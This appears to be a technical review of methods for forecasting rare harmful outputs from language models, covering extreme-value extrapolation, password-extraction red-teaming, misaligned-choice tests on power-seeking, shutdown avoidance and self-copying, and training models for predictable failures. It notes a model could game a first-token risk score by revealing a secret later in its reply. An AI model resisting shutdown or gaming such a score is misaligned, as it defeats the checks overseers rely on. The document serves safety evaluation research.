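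To test the forecasts of worst-query risk, the researchers split the queries into evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 and separate deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They measured accuracy mainly by log error, which is how many orders of magnitude the forecast was from the true value. The table gives the average log errors for these experiments and the later ones.

| What the probability measures | Forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal baseline |
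|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed harmful sentence | Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Key word of that sentence | Behavior frequency | 0.80 | 3.7 |
| One fixed harmful sentence | Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Key word anywhere in sampled answers | Worst-query risk | 0.17 | not computed |
| Key word anywhere in sampled answers | Behavior frequency | 0.76 | not computed |
| Misaligned multiple-choice answer | Worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
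| Misaligned multiple-choice answer | Behavior frequency | 1.05 | 4.1 |

For the fixed sentences, forecasts of worst-query risk had an average log error of 1.7, which corresponds to a factor of about 50. Yet 72% of forecasts fell within a factor of ten, so if both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The absolute errors were all below 0.02, because a model rarely produces one exact sentence even when the query is effective.

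Increasing the evaluation set from 100 to 1,000 queries cut the method's average log error from about 2.0 to 1.3, while the baseline barely improved, from 2.4 to 2.3. Jones and colleagues report that 86% of forecasts extrapolating from 900 queries to 90,000 were within one order of magnitude of the actual value.

The direction of the errors matters too, since an underestimate can lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated in 34% of cases and the baseline in 72%, often by a larger margin. Jones and colleagues treat a rate of 50% as unbiased, but the method's target is Q(n), and even a perfect forecast of Q(n) would be too low about 63% of the time. The method is therefore quite strongly biased toward overestimation. They also found that the overestimates grew with the length of the extrapolation.

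The method's advantage was larger for behavior frequency. Jones and colleagues drew 1,000 random evaluation sets for each topic, set thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, and made forecasts only where fewer than one query in m exceeded the threshold. The baseline's log error rose from 3.3 with 100 test queries to 4.0 with 1,000, while the method's fell from 0.84 to 0.76. Averaging the method's forecasts over all the evaluation sets halved its error to about 0.4. Roughly half of the error therefore came from which queries happened to be in the evaluation set, and a developer with only one set can't remove that part by averaging.

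To study aggregate risk, the researchers simulated deployments of up to 500,000 queries by drawing repeatedly from their 100,000. They found that the chance of at least one harmful output could be high even when no single query had a high probability of eliciting one.

### Sampling real answers

A model can give the same dangerous information in many ways, and a fixed sentence captures only one of them. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling whole answers and counting those that contained the key word anywhere. They kept only the topics for which the first 100 queries all had elicitation probabilities below 0.5, because these are the cases in which a developer needs a forecast.

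Estimating the elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling took 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries, or a million answers per set of queries. A query with an elicitation probability of 0.1% still has a 90% chance of showing no failures in 100 answers. Its estimated probability is then zero, which has no finite score. When fewer than ten queries had any failures, the researchers took 500 answers per query instead. They couldn't fit the baseline because it requires a score for every query.

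Many of the tails, but not all, looked roughly straight on a logarithmic plot. Forecasts of worst-query risk for deployments of 1,000 to 10,000 queries had an average log error of 0.17, or a factor of about 1.5, compared with 0.47 when the highest elicitation probability in the evaluation set was used as the forecast. The average absolute error was 0.17 according to the main text and 0.12 according to the appendix, compared with 0.29 for the simpler method.

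The most useful result is for deployments in which the highest elicitation probability was below 0.5 in the test but later rose above it. The method predicted a value above 0.5 in 75% of these cases. This figure doesn't measure how often the method would raise a false alarm, which a developer would also want to know because the method tends to overestimate.

These results are more relevant to developers than those for fixed sentences, but they are also easier to achieve. The deployments were at most 100 times as large as the evaluation sets, and log errors are small when the true probability is near 1. Judging answers by their key words was also crude, since an answer can contain the key word without being useful.

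### Misaligned choices

The method can also forecast failures that no user is trying to cause. Companies often adapt a language model with a system prompt, standing instructions that might tell it to act as a patient medical assistant. Some system prompts could make a model more likely to act against its developers' wishes. To test this, Jones and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write about 100,000 system prompts by combining 21 fields of work with 15 tones and several levels of detail.

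Under each system prompt, the model answered multiple-choice questions that each had one misaligned option. There were 41 questions about seeking power, 33 about avoiding shutdown and 33 about copying itself or sensitive information elsewhere. One question was whether it would resist a temporary shutdown needed for an update. The elicitation probability was the chance that the model chose the misaligned option, so the system prompt served as the query.

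The Gumbel-tail method forecast the highest probability on a single question with an average absolute error of 0.05, against 0.12 for the baseline. Many of these cases were easy, however, because some system prompt in the evaluation set had already pushed the probability above 0.5. Without those cases, the method's advantage was smaller, with errors of 0.14 against 0.18. When the researchers combined random groups of ten questions into one measure, the two methods did about equally well, with errors of 0.07 for the Gumbel-tail method and 0.06 for the baseline.

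The method was again much better at forecasting behavior frequency, here the fraction of system prompts under which the model preferred the misaligned option. Its log error was 1.05, compared with 4.1 for the baseline. An error of one order of magnitude is still large, since it could mean that a thousand customers get a misaligned assistant when the forecast was a hundred.

### Choosing where to spend a testing budget

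Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to plan red-teaming, in which testers deliberately look for failures. A tester could pay for many queries written by Claude 3.5 Haiku or for fewer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the researchers priced at 10 to 100 times as much. From a small sample of each model's queries, they forecast which option would produce the query with the highest elicitation probability.

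Over 223 combinations of sample size, budget and price, the method chose correctly 63% of the time, a modest improvement on the 54% achieved by always picking the option that won more often. It was right in 79% of cases where the two results differed by more than two orders of magnitude, so it is more helpful when the choice matters.

In one example, Sonnet's queries were riskier than Haiku's, and their risk also rose faster with the number of queries. The slope of the line therefore depends on who writes the queries as well as on the model that answers them. Pernice and Aranguri similarly suggest, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, that the scaling law may reflect how harmfulness varies among a dataset's prompts more than it reflects the model's outputs. If so, a slope measured on machine-written attacks may not apply to ordinary users' queries, even for the same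 model.

### How far the evidence reaches

The largest deployments in the experiments were less than a thousand times the size of the evaluation sets. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they could have tested all of these queries directly, but kept the deployments small because they needed the true answer for comparison. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries with only "slightly more extrapolation" on a logarithmic plot. But going from 1,000 queries to 2.5 billion is an extrapolation of more than six orders of magnitude, at least twice as far as they tested, and the ten points that set the slope span only one order of magnitude.

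The forecasts also lack error bars. Jones and colleagues suggest adding them, and checking which type of extreme value distribution fits best and whether the evaluation set is large enough to reach the tail. The results for different evaluation sets show that a single unlucky set can give a misleading line that still fits its ten points well.

All the experiments drew their evaluation and deployment queries from the same source, but real attackers adapt to the model, and ordinary users find new uses for it as it improves. The authors hope that past traffic or a small trial release will be representative enough for many risks. They also propose running the forecast during deployment, when developers could track the highest elicitation probability so far and estimate how much longer the system can run at low risk. This would shorten the extrapolation and make changes in usage easier to notice.

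The tested models all date from 2024. The experiments covered single answers and multiple-choice questions, but not AI agents carrying out long tasks, where a failure may depend on many steps.

### Later uses of the method

Several later papers treat the forecast as one of a larger set of methods. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) lists it among rare-event methods for language models as the one that extrapolates to extreme outcomes. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) cites it in connection with a gap in the approach its team used at OpenAI. They have an unreleased model answer real past conversations and count the failures. A simulation of 1 million conversations would probably miss a failure that happens once in 10 million. The real conversations would,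 however, be a more natural source of test queries for the forecast than the machine-written ones Jones and colleagues used.

Other researchers have worked on the forecast's inputs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes using elicitation probabilities measured by splitting. Angell and colleagues criticize the use of handwritten target sentences and instead use importance sampling to estimate how often a judge would find the model's answers harmful.

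Angell and colleagues then used their estimates to make their own forecast. They took 309 harmful requests, each reworded 25 times, and randomly assigned 30% of the resulting 7,725 queries to an evaluation set and the rest to a deployment set. They estimated the distribution F of elicitation probabilities from the evaluation set and applied the formula F^n for a maximum, which predicted the worst-query risk in the deployment set well. This was an easy test, though, because the deployment set was only a little more than twice as large as the evaluation set and, with 25 rewordings of each request, almost every request would have had versions in both.

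Schwarzer and Niekum tested the Gumbel-tail method itself more severely. They built a game in which users try to get a secret password out of a model, because repeating the experiments on dangerous substances would have meant releasing material that could help people cause harm. They also tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, where it was too low for all eleven models.

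## When does the forecast miss, and can the model be trained to fit it?

The Gumbel-tail method can miss badly even when the evaluation set and the deployment are random draws from the same distribution. In *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) split the method's error by cause: noise in a small sample, bending in the tail, and rare kinds of query missing from the evaluation set. They then change the model instead of the forecast, training it so that the method predicts its failures more accurately.

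### Noise in the ten highest scores

The depth of a score is y = −log S, where S is the fraction of queries that score higher, and q(y) is the score at depth y. One query in e^y reaches depth y, so the highest of M test scores has a depth of about log M, and the highest of N deployment scores has a depth of about log N. The Gumbel-tail method fits a straight line to q(y) at the ten highest test scores and extends it to depth log N.

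Subtracting the actual highest deployment score from the forecast gives

forecast error = rank term + curvature term − occupancy term + remainder,

so a positive error means that the forecast is too high.

The rank term would remain even if the tail were straight. It arises because the highest scores in a sample fall at random depths, while the method assigns them fixed ones. It equals a random number times the slope of q at depth log M. The distribution of that number depends only on N/M and how many scores are used to fit the line, so it is the same for every model. With ten scores, the number averages 0.28 when the deployment is twice as large as the evaluation set, 0.79 at ten times, 1.53 at 100 times and 2.26 at 1,000 times.

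The method therefore tends to overestimate risk. On a straight tail, its average forecast for a deployment 100 times as large as the evaluation set is the correct value for a deployment 460 times as large. In the earlier example of a deployment of 100,000 queries, a line with a = −2 gave a worst-query risk of 64%. If that were the true risk, the average forecast score from evaluation sets of 1,000 queries would correspond to a risk of about 85%. This bias may help explain why the overestimates that Jones and colleagues found grew with the length of the extrapolation.

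Most of the bias comes from the plotting positions, the fixed survival probabilities that the method assigns to the top scores. It places the highest of M scores at a depth of log(M + 1), but the true depth averages about log M + 0.58. The second-highest score is also placed too shallow, but only by about 0.25. The top scores are therefore too close together in depth, which makes the fitted score rise too fast with depth. Regressing log survival on the score and then inverting the line makes the fitted score rise even faster.

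A developer can't treat this bias as a safety margin, because the noise is larger. With 44 test queries and 891 deployment queries, the random number has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of about 3.1, so forecasts can easily be too low. Schwarzer and Niekum derive plotting positions that remove the bias exactly and reduce the mean squared error from 10.4 to 7.1, in units of the squared slope. They also show that this error can't fall below 5.1 for any forecast that uses only the top ten scores and shifts and rescales with them.

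### Tails that bend

The curvature term is the error from fitting a straight line to a curved tail. It makes the forecast too high when the tail is lighter than exponential, as with the normal distribution, and too low when the tail is heavier. This term shrinks relative to the rank term as the evaluation set grows if the tail is well-behaved, but not if the tail follows a power law or has an upper limit. In those two cases, the remainder can also be large.

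Fitting the line to more scores, like lowering the threshold, reduces the noise but increases the error caused by bending. Schwarzer and Niekum tested this on WildChat, a collection of about a million real conversations with ChatGPT. For one score, which measured how improbable the replies were under a model, fitting the line to 500 scores instead of 10 made the average error almost six times as large.

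Forecasts from 5,000 test prompts to 50,000 deployment prompts were too high on average for reply length and for a toxicity rating, probably because these scores approach an upper limit. The real scores level off beyond the test set, but the fitted line keeps rising.

### A dangerous kind of query that the test lacks

Suppose that a small share ε of queries belongs to a much more dangerous kind than the rest. The chance that the evaluation set contains none of them while the deployment contains at least one is

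(1 − ε)^M × [1 − (1 − ε)^N].

When all the test scores come from ordinary queries, the highest deployment score may still come from a dangerous one. The occupancy term is the amount by which the highest dangerous score exceeds the highest ordinary one, and it makes the forecast too low.

The password game shows how easily this can happen. A system prompt gives the model a secret password and tells it never to reveal it, and each user prompt tries to extract it. The elicitation probability is the chance that the model's first token, a word or word fragment, is the password. Most prompts come from four families of moderately effective attacks, but 0.32% are much stronger because a computer search optimized them against this model. By the formula, a test set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of the strong attacks, and a deployment of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least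 one. The chance of both is 82%.

In a later version of the game with stricter instructions, the forecast for one password was too low by 10.1 orders of magnitude. This error was larger than those from 199 of 200 other random splits of the same prompts, but the typical error for that password was still 5.3 orders of magnitude.

Even when test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, the test can miss kinds of queries that appear in deployment, because it contains far fewer queries. Any kind of query with a frequency between about 1/N and 1/M will probably appear in deployment but not in the test. For an evaluation set of 1,000 and a day of 2.5 billion queries, that range runs from one in a thousand to one in 2.5 billion. A difference between the two distributions would add further error.

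A more flexible tail model wouldn't help if the evaluation set contains only ordinary prompts. A generalized Pareto distribution can fit a heavy tail, but it would still describe only those prompts. The ten points may lie on a perfectly straight line even if the forecast is wrong for other kinds of prompts.

A larger evaluation set helps if strong attacks aren't too rare. By the rule of three, a tester needs about 930 prompts for a 95% chance of including at least one. But a line fitted to one strong attack's score and nine ordinary scores describes neither kind of prompt well. The evaluation set would need about 3,100 prompts to contain ten strong attacks on average.

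Another idea is to sort the queries into kinds and estimate how much is missing. The missing mass is the probability that the next query belongs to a kind absent from the sample. The Good–Turing estimator takes this to be the fraction of sampled queries whose kind appears exactly once. According to a bound given in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the estimate from m queries is, with probability 1 − γ, within

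1/m + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ)/m)

of the truth. At 95% confidence, this allows an error of 79 percentage points with 44 queries and 16 points with 1,000. Reducing it to 0.32 points, the share of strong attacks in the password game, would take about 2.5 million queries. Actual errors are often smaller than this worst-case bound, but a tester can't count on that.

A better estimator cannot remove the difficulty entirely. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2015) proves that no method can estimate the missing mass to within a small relative error for every distribution, however large the sample. The proof uses pairs of distributions that can produce identical samples even though one has 1.4 times as much missing mass as the other. The paper extends the result to estimating the chance that a new observation will exceed the largest so far, which is the basic problem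 of extreme value forecasting.

The theorem rules out a universal guarantee, but it doesn't show that large errors are common. The failure probability in the proof is only about one in 10,000, though the proof wasn't optimized to find the largest possible value. The paper also shows that estimation becomes possible under further assumptions, such as that the frequencies of the kinds follow a power law. For the Gumbel-tail method, the corresponding assumption is that the unseen part of the tail continues the line through the visible part.

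### Eleven models on real prompts

To test the forecast on prompts not designed to defeat it, Schwarzer and Niekum took 85,601 English prompts from conversations that WildChat marks as toxic. They defined the elicitation probability as the chance that the model's reply would begin with a word from a list of offensive words. For each of eleven openly available models, they drew 44 test prompts at random, forecast the worst-query risk for deployments of several sizes, and repeated this 200 times for each size.

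The forecast was too low for every model at some deployment sizes. For each model, the table gives the forecast's median error at the size where it did worst.

| Qwen3 model (parameters) | Too low by a factor of | Gemma 3 model (parameters) | Too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8 | 270 million | 55 |
| 1.7 billion | 46 | 1 billion | 5 |
| 4 billion | 26 | 4 billion | 34 |
| 8 billion | 26 | 12 billion | 160 |
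| 14 billion | 28 | 27 billion | 246 |
| 32 billion | 19 | | |

Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

This test is harsh because picking the worst deployment size for each model makes the errors look larger than they would at a size chosen in advance. The evaluation sets were also very small. The top ten scores were almost a quarter of the 44 scores in a set, compared with 1% of the largest evaluation sets that Jones and colleagues used, so the line reflected fairly ordinary prompts as well as the tail. The test measures only the total error, so it can't show whether the cause was a missing kind of prompt or a tail heavier than exponential.

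The size of the evaluation set can change the direction of the error. In a separate analysis of the smallest Qwen3 model with a similar score, the forecast was too low on average with 1,000 test prompts and 10,000 in deployment. It was slightly too high with 5,000 and 50,000, and much too high with 25,000 and 250,000. The last result is less reliable because the deployment was larger than the pool of 121,097 prompts, so the researchers drew some prompts repeatedly. Sampling from the pool also can't measure how risk grows beyond that number of prompts.

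### Training the model to fit the line

Instead of correcting the forecast, Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on a narrower goal. They take a large set of prompts, split it at random into a small evaluation set and a larger deployment set, make the forecast and compare it with the deployment set's highest scores. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

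L = Σⱼ wⱼ (forecast score for rank j − actual j-th highest score)².

The j-th highest of N scores is roughly the score that one query in N/j exceeds, so each rank tests the forecast at a different deployment size. The weights wⱼ make each order of magnitude of deployment size count equally. Both scores in the bracket depend on the model's parameters, so training can bring the two scores together.

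Training can also make a model more predictable by making it more dangerous. When the forecast is too high, raising the deployment scores reduces the loss. In an early version of the password game, training cut the average squared error from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%.

A gradient mask mostly prevents training from improving the fit by raising scores. It keeps each score's contribution to the gradient only if that contribution would lower the score. If the forecast is too low for a dangerous prompt, training can then reduce the error by making the prompt less dangerous, but not by increasing the test scores to raise the forecast. Some scores may still rise, because all prompts share the same parameters and a change that lowers one score may raise another.

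With the mask added to the early version, the leak probability fell sharply but the squared error rose to 6.4. That version used one split of the prompts throughout, and the model adapted to it. The final version draws a new split at every step, trains for longer, and penalizes changes in the model's other behavior.

### How much the forecasts improved

In the password game, the researchers trained a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters on 33 passwords and tested the forecast on seven others. The average squared error fell 44-fold, from 3.08 to 0.070, so the forecast leak probability was typically off by a factor of less than two instead of about 57. The paper's headline figure of about 60-fold is the average improvement over ten training runs.

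The second experiment used a small agent that crosses a grid to reach a goal. About 0.15% of the layouts contained traps, so an evaluation set of 96 layouts usually had none with traps, while a deployment of 1,920 had about three. The score was the agent's regret, meaning how far its expected reward fell short of the best possible.

The table compares the new training with two simpler approaches. Direct risk reduction trains the model to lower its risk scores (or, for the agent, to earn more reward) without regard to the forecast. Calibration leaves the model unchanged and corrects the forecast with a linear formula fitted to the training cases. Each number is the factor by which the squared error fell.

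| Method | Password game | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Training for predictability | about 60 | 14 |
| Training for predictability, then calibration | about 75 | 52 |
| Direct risk reduction | below 6 | 15 |
| Direct risk reduction, then calibration | below 6 | 26 |
| Calibration alone | below 6 | 6 |

On the grid, making the agent better improved the forecast as much as training it for predictability did, until calibration was added. In the password game, training for predictability and training to reduce risk directly both lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude. The models trained for predictability still answered at least 14 of 16 ordinary prompts normally in every run, while those trained to reduce risk directly answered zero to nine.

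A first attempt with an 8-billion-parameter model reduced the squared error by a factor of only 1.44. That model leaked the password so often that there was little left to forecast, and the training was too short. With stricter instructions and new attacks, the error fell by an average factor of at least 131 at all four model sizes, although individual runs ranged from a factor of 6 to more than 3,000.

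Training pushed the risk scores far down and also squeezed them together, which shrinks any forecast error, so these large factors don't show that the tails became straighter. In one set of runs on the stricter game, the squared error fell 185-fold. But when Schwarzer and Niekum rescaled the trained model's log-probabilities to about their original spread, the error was five times as large as before training.

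They therefore developed a gentler version, called minimal-change training. It lets scores that have fallen rise again, but penalizes scores that go above their original values and changes in the scores' spread. This reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 (95% interval 2.3 to 4.4) on toxic WildChat prompts, with 250 test prompts and 2,050 in deployment, and by a factor of 4.4 on the stricter password game. Rescaling the spread made little difference to the WildChat result. The forecast improved for 33 of 40 sets of prompts not used in training.

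A 3.2-fold reduction in squared error makes the typical miss about 1.8 times smaller, which is useful but modest. This result is better evidence that training can change the shape of a tail than the 60-fold result is, and it comes from real prompts. However, each of the 40 sets contained at least one prompt that became riskier, in the worst case by a factor of about ten.

Training also requires the large deployment sets that a developer hopes to avoid testing. The authors expect training to be most useful when a developer needs many forecasts from small evaluation sets. A more serious limit is that the training data must include the dangerous kinds of prompt. The strong attacks were missing from most of the small evaluation sets, but the deployment sets used in training contained them. If no one has found a dangerous kind of prompt, training can't specifically target it.

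### Whether training spoils the score

Training a model to lower its risk score can make the score a worse measure of risk. In the password game, the score covers only the first token of the reply, so a model could lower the score by saying "Sure, the password is" before revealing the password.

Schwarzer and Niekum ran into a version of this problem in their first training runs on WildChat. All twelve models became easier to forecast, and the highest probability of an offensive first word fell by 47 to 83 orders of magnitude. But the models had stopped working. The ones they checked gave no usable reply to any of 16 ordinary prompts and mostly produced asterisks. They had applied the penalty for changing other behavior to the token that opens the model's reasoning instead of the first token of its reply. They don't count these runs as evidence for their method. The gentler version applied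 the penalty in the right place, and its WildChat models answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally.

They also repeated the forecasts for the models trained on the stricter password game, using five methods that training had not used, including a generalized Pareto fit. The squared error still fell by factors of 153 to 632. This suggests that training had not merely exploited a quirk of one forecasting method. But all five methods used the same first-token score, so they can't show whether that score still measures leaks.

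The second check addressed the objection more directly. The researchers sampled 8,064 longer replies from each version of a 4-billion-parameter model and searched them for the password. The original model leaked it in 388 replies, including 170 where it appeared only after the first token. Neither the model trained for predictability nor the one trained by direct risk reduction leaked it in any reply.

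This is good evidence that training had not just moved the leaks to later in the reply. But a search for the exact password could miss one that the model encoded or spelled out letter by letter, and finding no leaks in a sample only limits how high the leak rate could be. By the rule of three, 8,064 clean replies would rule out a leak rate above about 0.04% if the replies were independent. The true bound is weaker because the researchers sampled four replies to each prompt, so the replies were not independent.

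## Can the shape of a tail be measured from AI test scores?

The Gumbel-tail method assumes that the shape parameter ξ is 0. An evaluator could instead estimate ξ from each model's test scores and use it to compare models. If two chatbots have the same average toxicity in a test, the one with the larger ξ should produce worse extremes in a much larger deployment. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) looked for differences in ξ among four language models. None of the three results that initially looked like discoveries held up.

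### Five conditions for a fair comparison

Zhou asked whether ξ adds anything to two simpler statistics, the mean score and the average of the worst tenth of scores. This question only makes sense for models that already match on both, and only if the estimates of ξ are reliable. A pair of models therefore had to meet five conditions:

1. The means are nearly equal. The whole 95% interval for their difference must lie within a narrow band, equivalent to a shift of about 10% in a low toxicity probability.
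2. The averages of the worst tenth are nearly equal, within a band about twice as wide.
3. Each model has at least 500 excesses over the threshold.
4. The generalized Pareto distribution fits each model's excesses, according to the Anderson–Darling test, a standard check of a distribution against data.
5. Each estimate of ξ changes by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves by two percentage points in either direction, for example from the 97th percentile to the 95th or 99th.

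If a pair met all five criteria, Zhou counted the tails as different when the 95% intervals for ξ did not overlap and the estimates differed by more than 0.10. Zhou fixed these rules before the main runs.

The sample size came from the standard error of ξ, which is about (1 + ξ)/√k for k excesses. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d between two models at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs

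k ≥ 2(1.96 + 0.84)²(1 + ξ)²/d²

excesses per model, or about 15.7/d² when ξ is near 0.

| Difference in ξ | Excesses needed per model | Prompts needed if the top 5% are excesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 393 | 7,860 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 31,400 |
| 0.07 | 3,204 | 64,080 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 125,600 |

A difference of 0.10 in ξ is large enough to matter. In the earlier example, raising ξ from 0 to 0.1 nearly doubled the distance between the threshold and the once-in-a-million level. But detecting a difference of that size takes more prompts than many safety benchmarks contain.

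Zhou's rule is also stricter than the significance test behind the formula. In simulations with about 1,500 excesses per model, pairs whose true ξ differed by 0.15 passed 90% of the time. When the true difference was exactly 0.10, the pass rate leveled off near 46%, because about half of the estimates fell below the cutoff. Pairs with no true difference passed at most 4% of the time.

The four models were Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo, which has 12 billion parameters. Each completed 30,000 sentence openings from the RealToxicityPrompts collection. The Detoxify classifier gave each completion a toxicity probability between 0 and 1.

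### A large difference from a small sample

In a pilot study, Zhou added random noise to Qwen's internal representation of the prompts to see whether the tail would change. With 2,000 prompts per noise level, which gave only 100 excesses, the estimate of ξ rose from 0.69 without noise to 0.97 with moderate noise. The generalized Pareto distribution passed the goodness-of-fit test at every noise level. When Zhou repeated the comparison with 30,000 prompts, the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, so the difference shrank from 0.28 to 0.009.

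The pilot difference of 0.28 had a standard error of about 0.26, so it could easily have arisen by chance. The two 95% intervals, 0.24 to 1.00 and 0.65 to 1.33, also overlapped widely, and a careful reader would have doubted the effect even without a rule about sample size. The goodness-of-fit test did not reveal the problem because it checks only whether the excesses are consistent with a generalized Pareto distribution, and a hundred excesses can pass that test while leaving the shape parameter ξ almost undetermined.

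### Scores that cannot exceed 1

Even the full-size estimates of about 0.9 were misleading. A positive ξ describes a tail with no upper limit, but a probability can't exceed 1. Zhou found a positive ξ for all four models when fitting the top 5% of their toxicity probabilities, and three of the four fits failed the goodness-of-fit test.

Zhou then converted each probability s to its logit, ln[s/(1 − s)], which has no upper or lower limit. On the logit scale the heavy tails disappeared, and with the threshold at the 99th percentile all four fits passed.

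| Model | ξ from probabilities, top 5% | ξ from logits, top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.98 | −0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.93 | −0.10 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1.21 | −0.18 |

Zhou attributes the false heavy tails to the upper limit, but the change of scale can also explain them. When a probability s is small, its logit is close to ln s. If the logits have an exponential tail, so that the chance of a logit above x is proportional to e^(−x/σ), then the chance of a probability above t is proportional to t^(−1/σ), which is a power law with ξ = σ. The same scores therefore have ξ = 0 as logits and a positive ξ as probabilities, until the probabilities come close to 1 and the upper limit cuts off the power law.

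The ceiling has a more obvious effect at higher thresholds. When Zhou fitted only the top 1% of Mistral-Nemo's probabilities, the estimate of ξ fell from 1.21 to −1.01. About 14% of those probabilities were above 0.9. The generalized Pareto distribution that best fits values bunched near the ceiling like this is close to uniform, which corresponds to ξ = −1.

The choice of measurement scale causes the same difficulty in oceanography. Wadsworth, Tawn and Jonathan (2010), in *Accounting for Choice of Measurement Scale in Extreme Value Modeling*, analyzed one set of North Sea wave data in two ways. Wave height gave ξ = −0.12, which implies a maximum possible wave. The square of the height, which is proportional to the drag force on an offshore structure, gave ξ = 0.11, which implies no maximum. The estimated height of the 100-year wave was 14.7 meters in the first analysis and 16.3 meters in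 the second. In theory, squaring a quantity leaves its limiting ξ unchanged if that limit is 0 or negative, so a disagreement of this kind can arise simply because real samples are far from the limit.

The ξ for a model's toxicity therefore depends on how toxicity is scored, and no single value is the true one. The elicitation score, which also has no upper limit, is nearly equal to the logit for probabilities close to 1. It compresses small probabilities much more than the logit does, so in that range a tail that is straight on one scale is curved on the other.

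Rescaling the scores cannot restore distinctions that the classifier did not make. Detoxify's probability measures how clearly a text counts as toxic, not how much harm it could do. Zhou lists three Mistral-Nemo completions that scored between 0.995 and 0.998: a violent threat in a story, a sports fan's rant and a quoted argument.

### One threshold out of five

Zhou used logits to compare all six pairs of models at five thresholds, from the 95th to the 99th percentile. At the 97th percentile, Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B met every condition except stability. Their estimates differed by 0.139, and the intervals did not overlap. Someone who tried only that threshold could have reported a real difference in tail shape. But Qwen's estimate moved by more than 0.05 when the threshold changed by two percentage points, and no pair passed at any of the other four thresholds. Over a wider range of thresholds,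 starting at the 70th percentile, the standard deviation of each model's estimate was between 0.11 and 0.19.

The stability condition is rather crude, however. Zhou had no theoretical basis for the limit of 0.05. Raising the threshold from the 97th to the 99th percentile reduces the number of excesses from 900 to 300. Even if the tail were exactly generalized Pareto with ξ = 0, sampling noise alone would move the estimate by more than 0.05 about 29% of the time. Since both models must be stable in both directions, a pair with a real difference would fail nearly half the time.

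Passing isn't strong evidence either. Belzile and Davison note that estimates from nearby thresholds are strongly correlated, as expected, since they share many of the same excesses. A forecast can also be steadier than the estimate of ξ it is based on, as it was with their rainfall data, so an evaluator who wants a forecast should check how much the forecast itself changes.

### How much the negative result can support

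For the final comparison, Zhou used the 99th percentile, the only threshold at which the logit fits passed for all four models, and acknowledges choosing it after seeing the data. Five of the six pairs differed too much in their means or worst-tenth averages to be comparable. The verdict therefore depends on the remaining pair, Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B. Their estimates of ξ differed by 0.095, just below the cutoff of 0.10, and their intervals overlapped. Doubling the tolerances for the mean and the worst-tenth average would admit two more pairs, but neither pair's estimates of ξ differed by more than 0.10.

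The evidence is weaker than the 30,000 prompts suggest, because the top 1% of scores contains only 300 excesses, below the protocol's minimum of 500. According to the sample-size formula, a test with 300 excesses per model can reliably detect only a difference of about 0.23 or more. The observed difference has a standard error of about 0.08, so the data are compatible with no difference and with one of more than 0.2.

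Zhou therefore reports finding no difference above the cutoff in the one comparable pair, but does not claim that none exists. The study used a single set of prompts, and the protocol has not yet confirmed a difference in tail shape on real data. Zhou considers the average of the worst tenth the more appropriate statistic for this toxicity test.

Zhou also rescored the completions by improbability, measured as the average negative log-probability per token under Qwen2.5-3B. This score has no upper limit, yet the generalized Pareto distribution failed the goodness-of-fit test for every model at all three thresholds Zhou tried. Zhou's examples from the upper tail include JavaScript code, a stray end-of-text marker and some stilted instructions. A single distribution is unlikely to fit such a mixture, just as one line could not fit both the ordinary and the strong attacks in the password game.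 Even a perfect fit would not have helped much to predict harm, because text such as stray code can be improbable without being harmful.

### A good fit to the wrong quantity

Researchers faced a similar problem years earlier with image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after a change too small for a person to notice. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced a score called CLEVER, which estimates how much a picture can change before the classifier mislabels it.

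Let g be the margin by which the classifier's score for its chosen label exceeds its score for some other label. If the margin can't fall by more than L per unit of change in the image, then no change smaller than g/L can switch the label. With a margin of 2 and L = 10, for example, no change smaller than 0.2 can switch it. L is the steepest slope of the margin anywhere near the image, and since nobody can check every point, CLEVER estimates it from a sample. It takes 500 batches of 1,024 random points around the image and keeps the steepest slope in each batch. It then fits an extreme value distribution with negative ξ to these 500 values and uses the distribution's upper limit as the estimate of L.

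The distribution passed a goodness-of-fit test for nearly all images, but the good fit did not prevent some CLEVER scores from being too high. A score is too high if an attack succeeds with a smaller change to the image. With the more revealing of two attacks, this happened for at most 4% of images on two large classifiers and for 15% to 25% on another, Inception-v3. Weng and colleagues considered these errors fairly small.

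Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". Suppose a vulnerable classifier first rounds each pixel to one of about 255 levels. Its output then changes only in jumps and is flat everywhere else. Random points almost never land on a jump, so every sampled slope is zero and CLEVER rates the classifier as extremely robust, although rounding has barely changed how it works.

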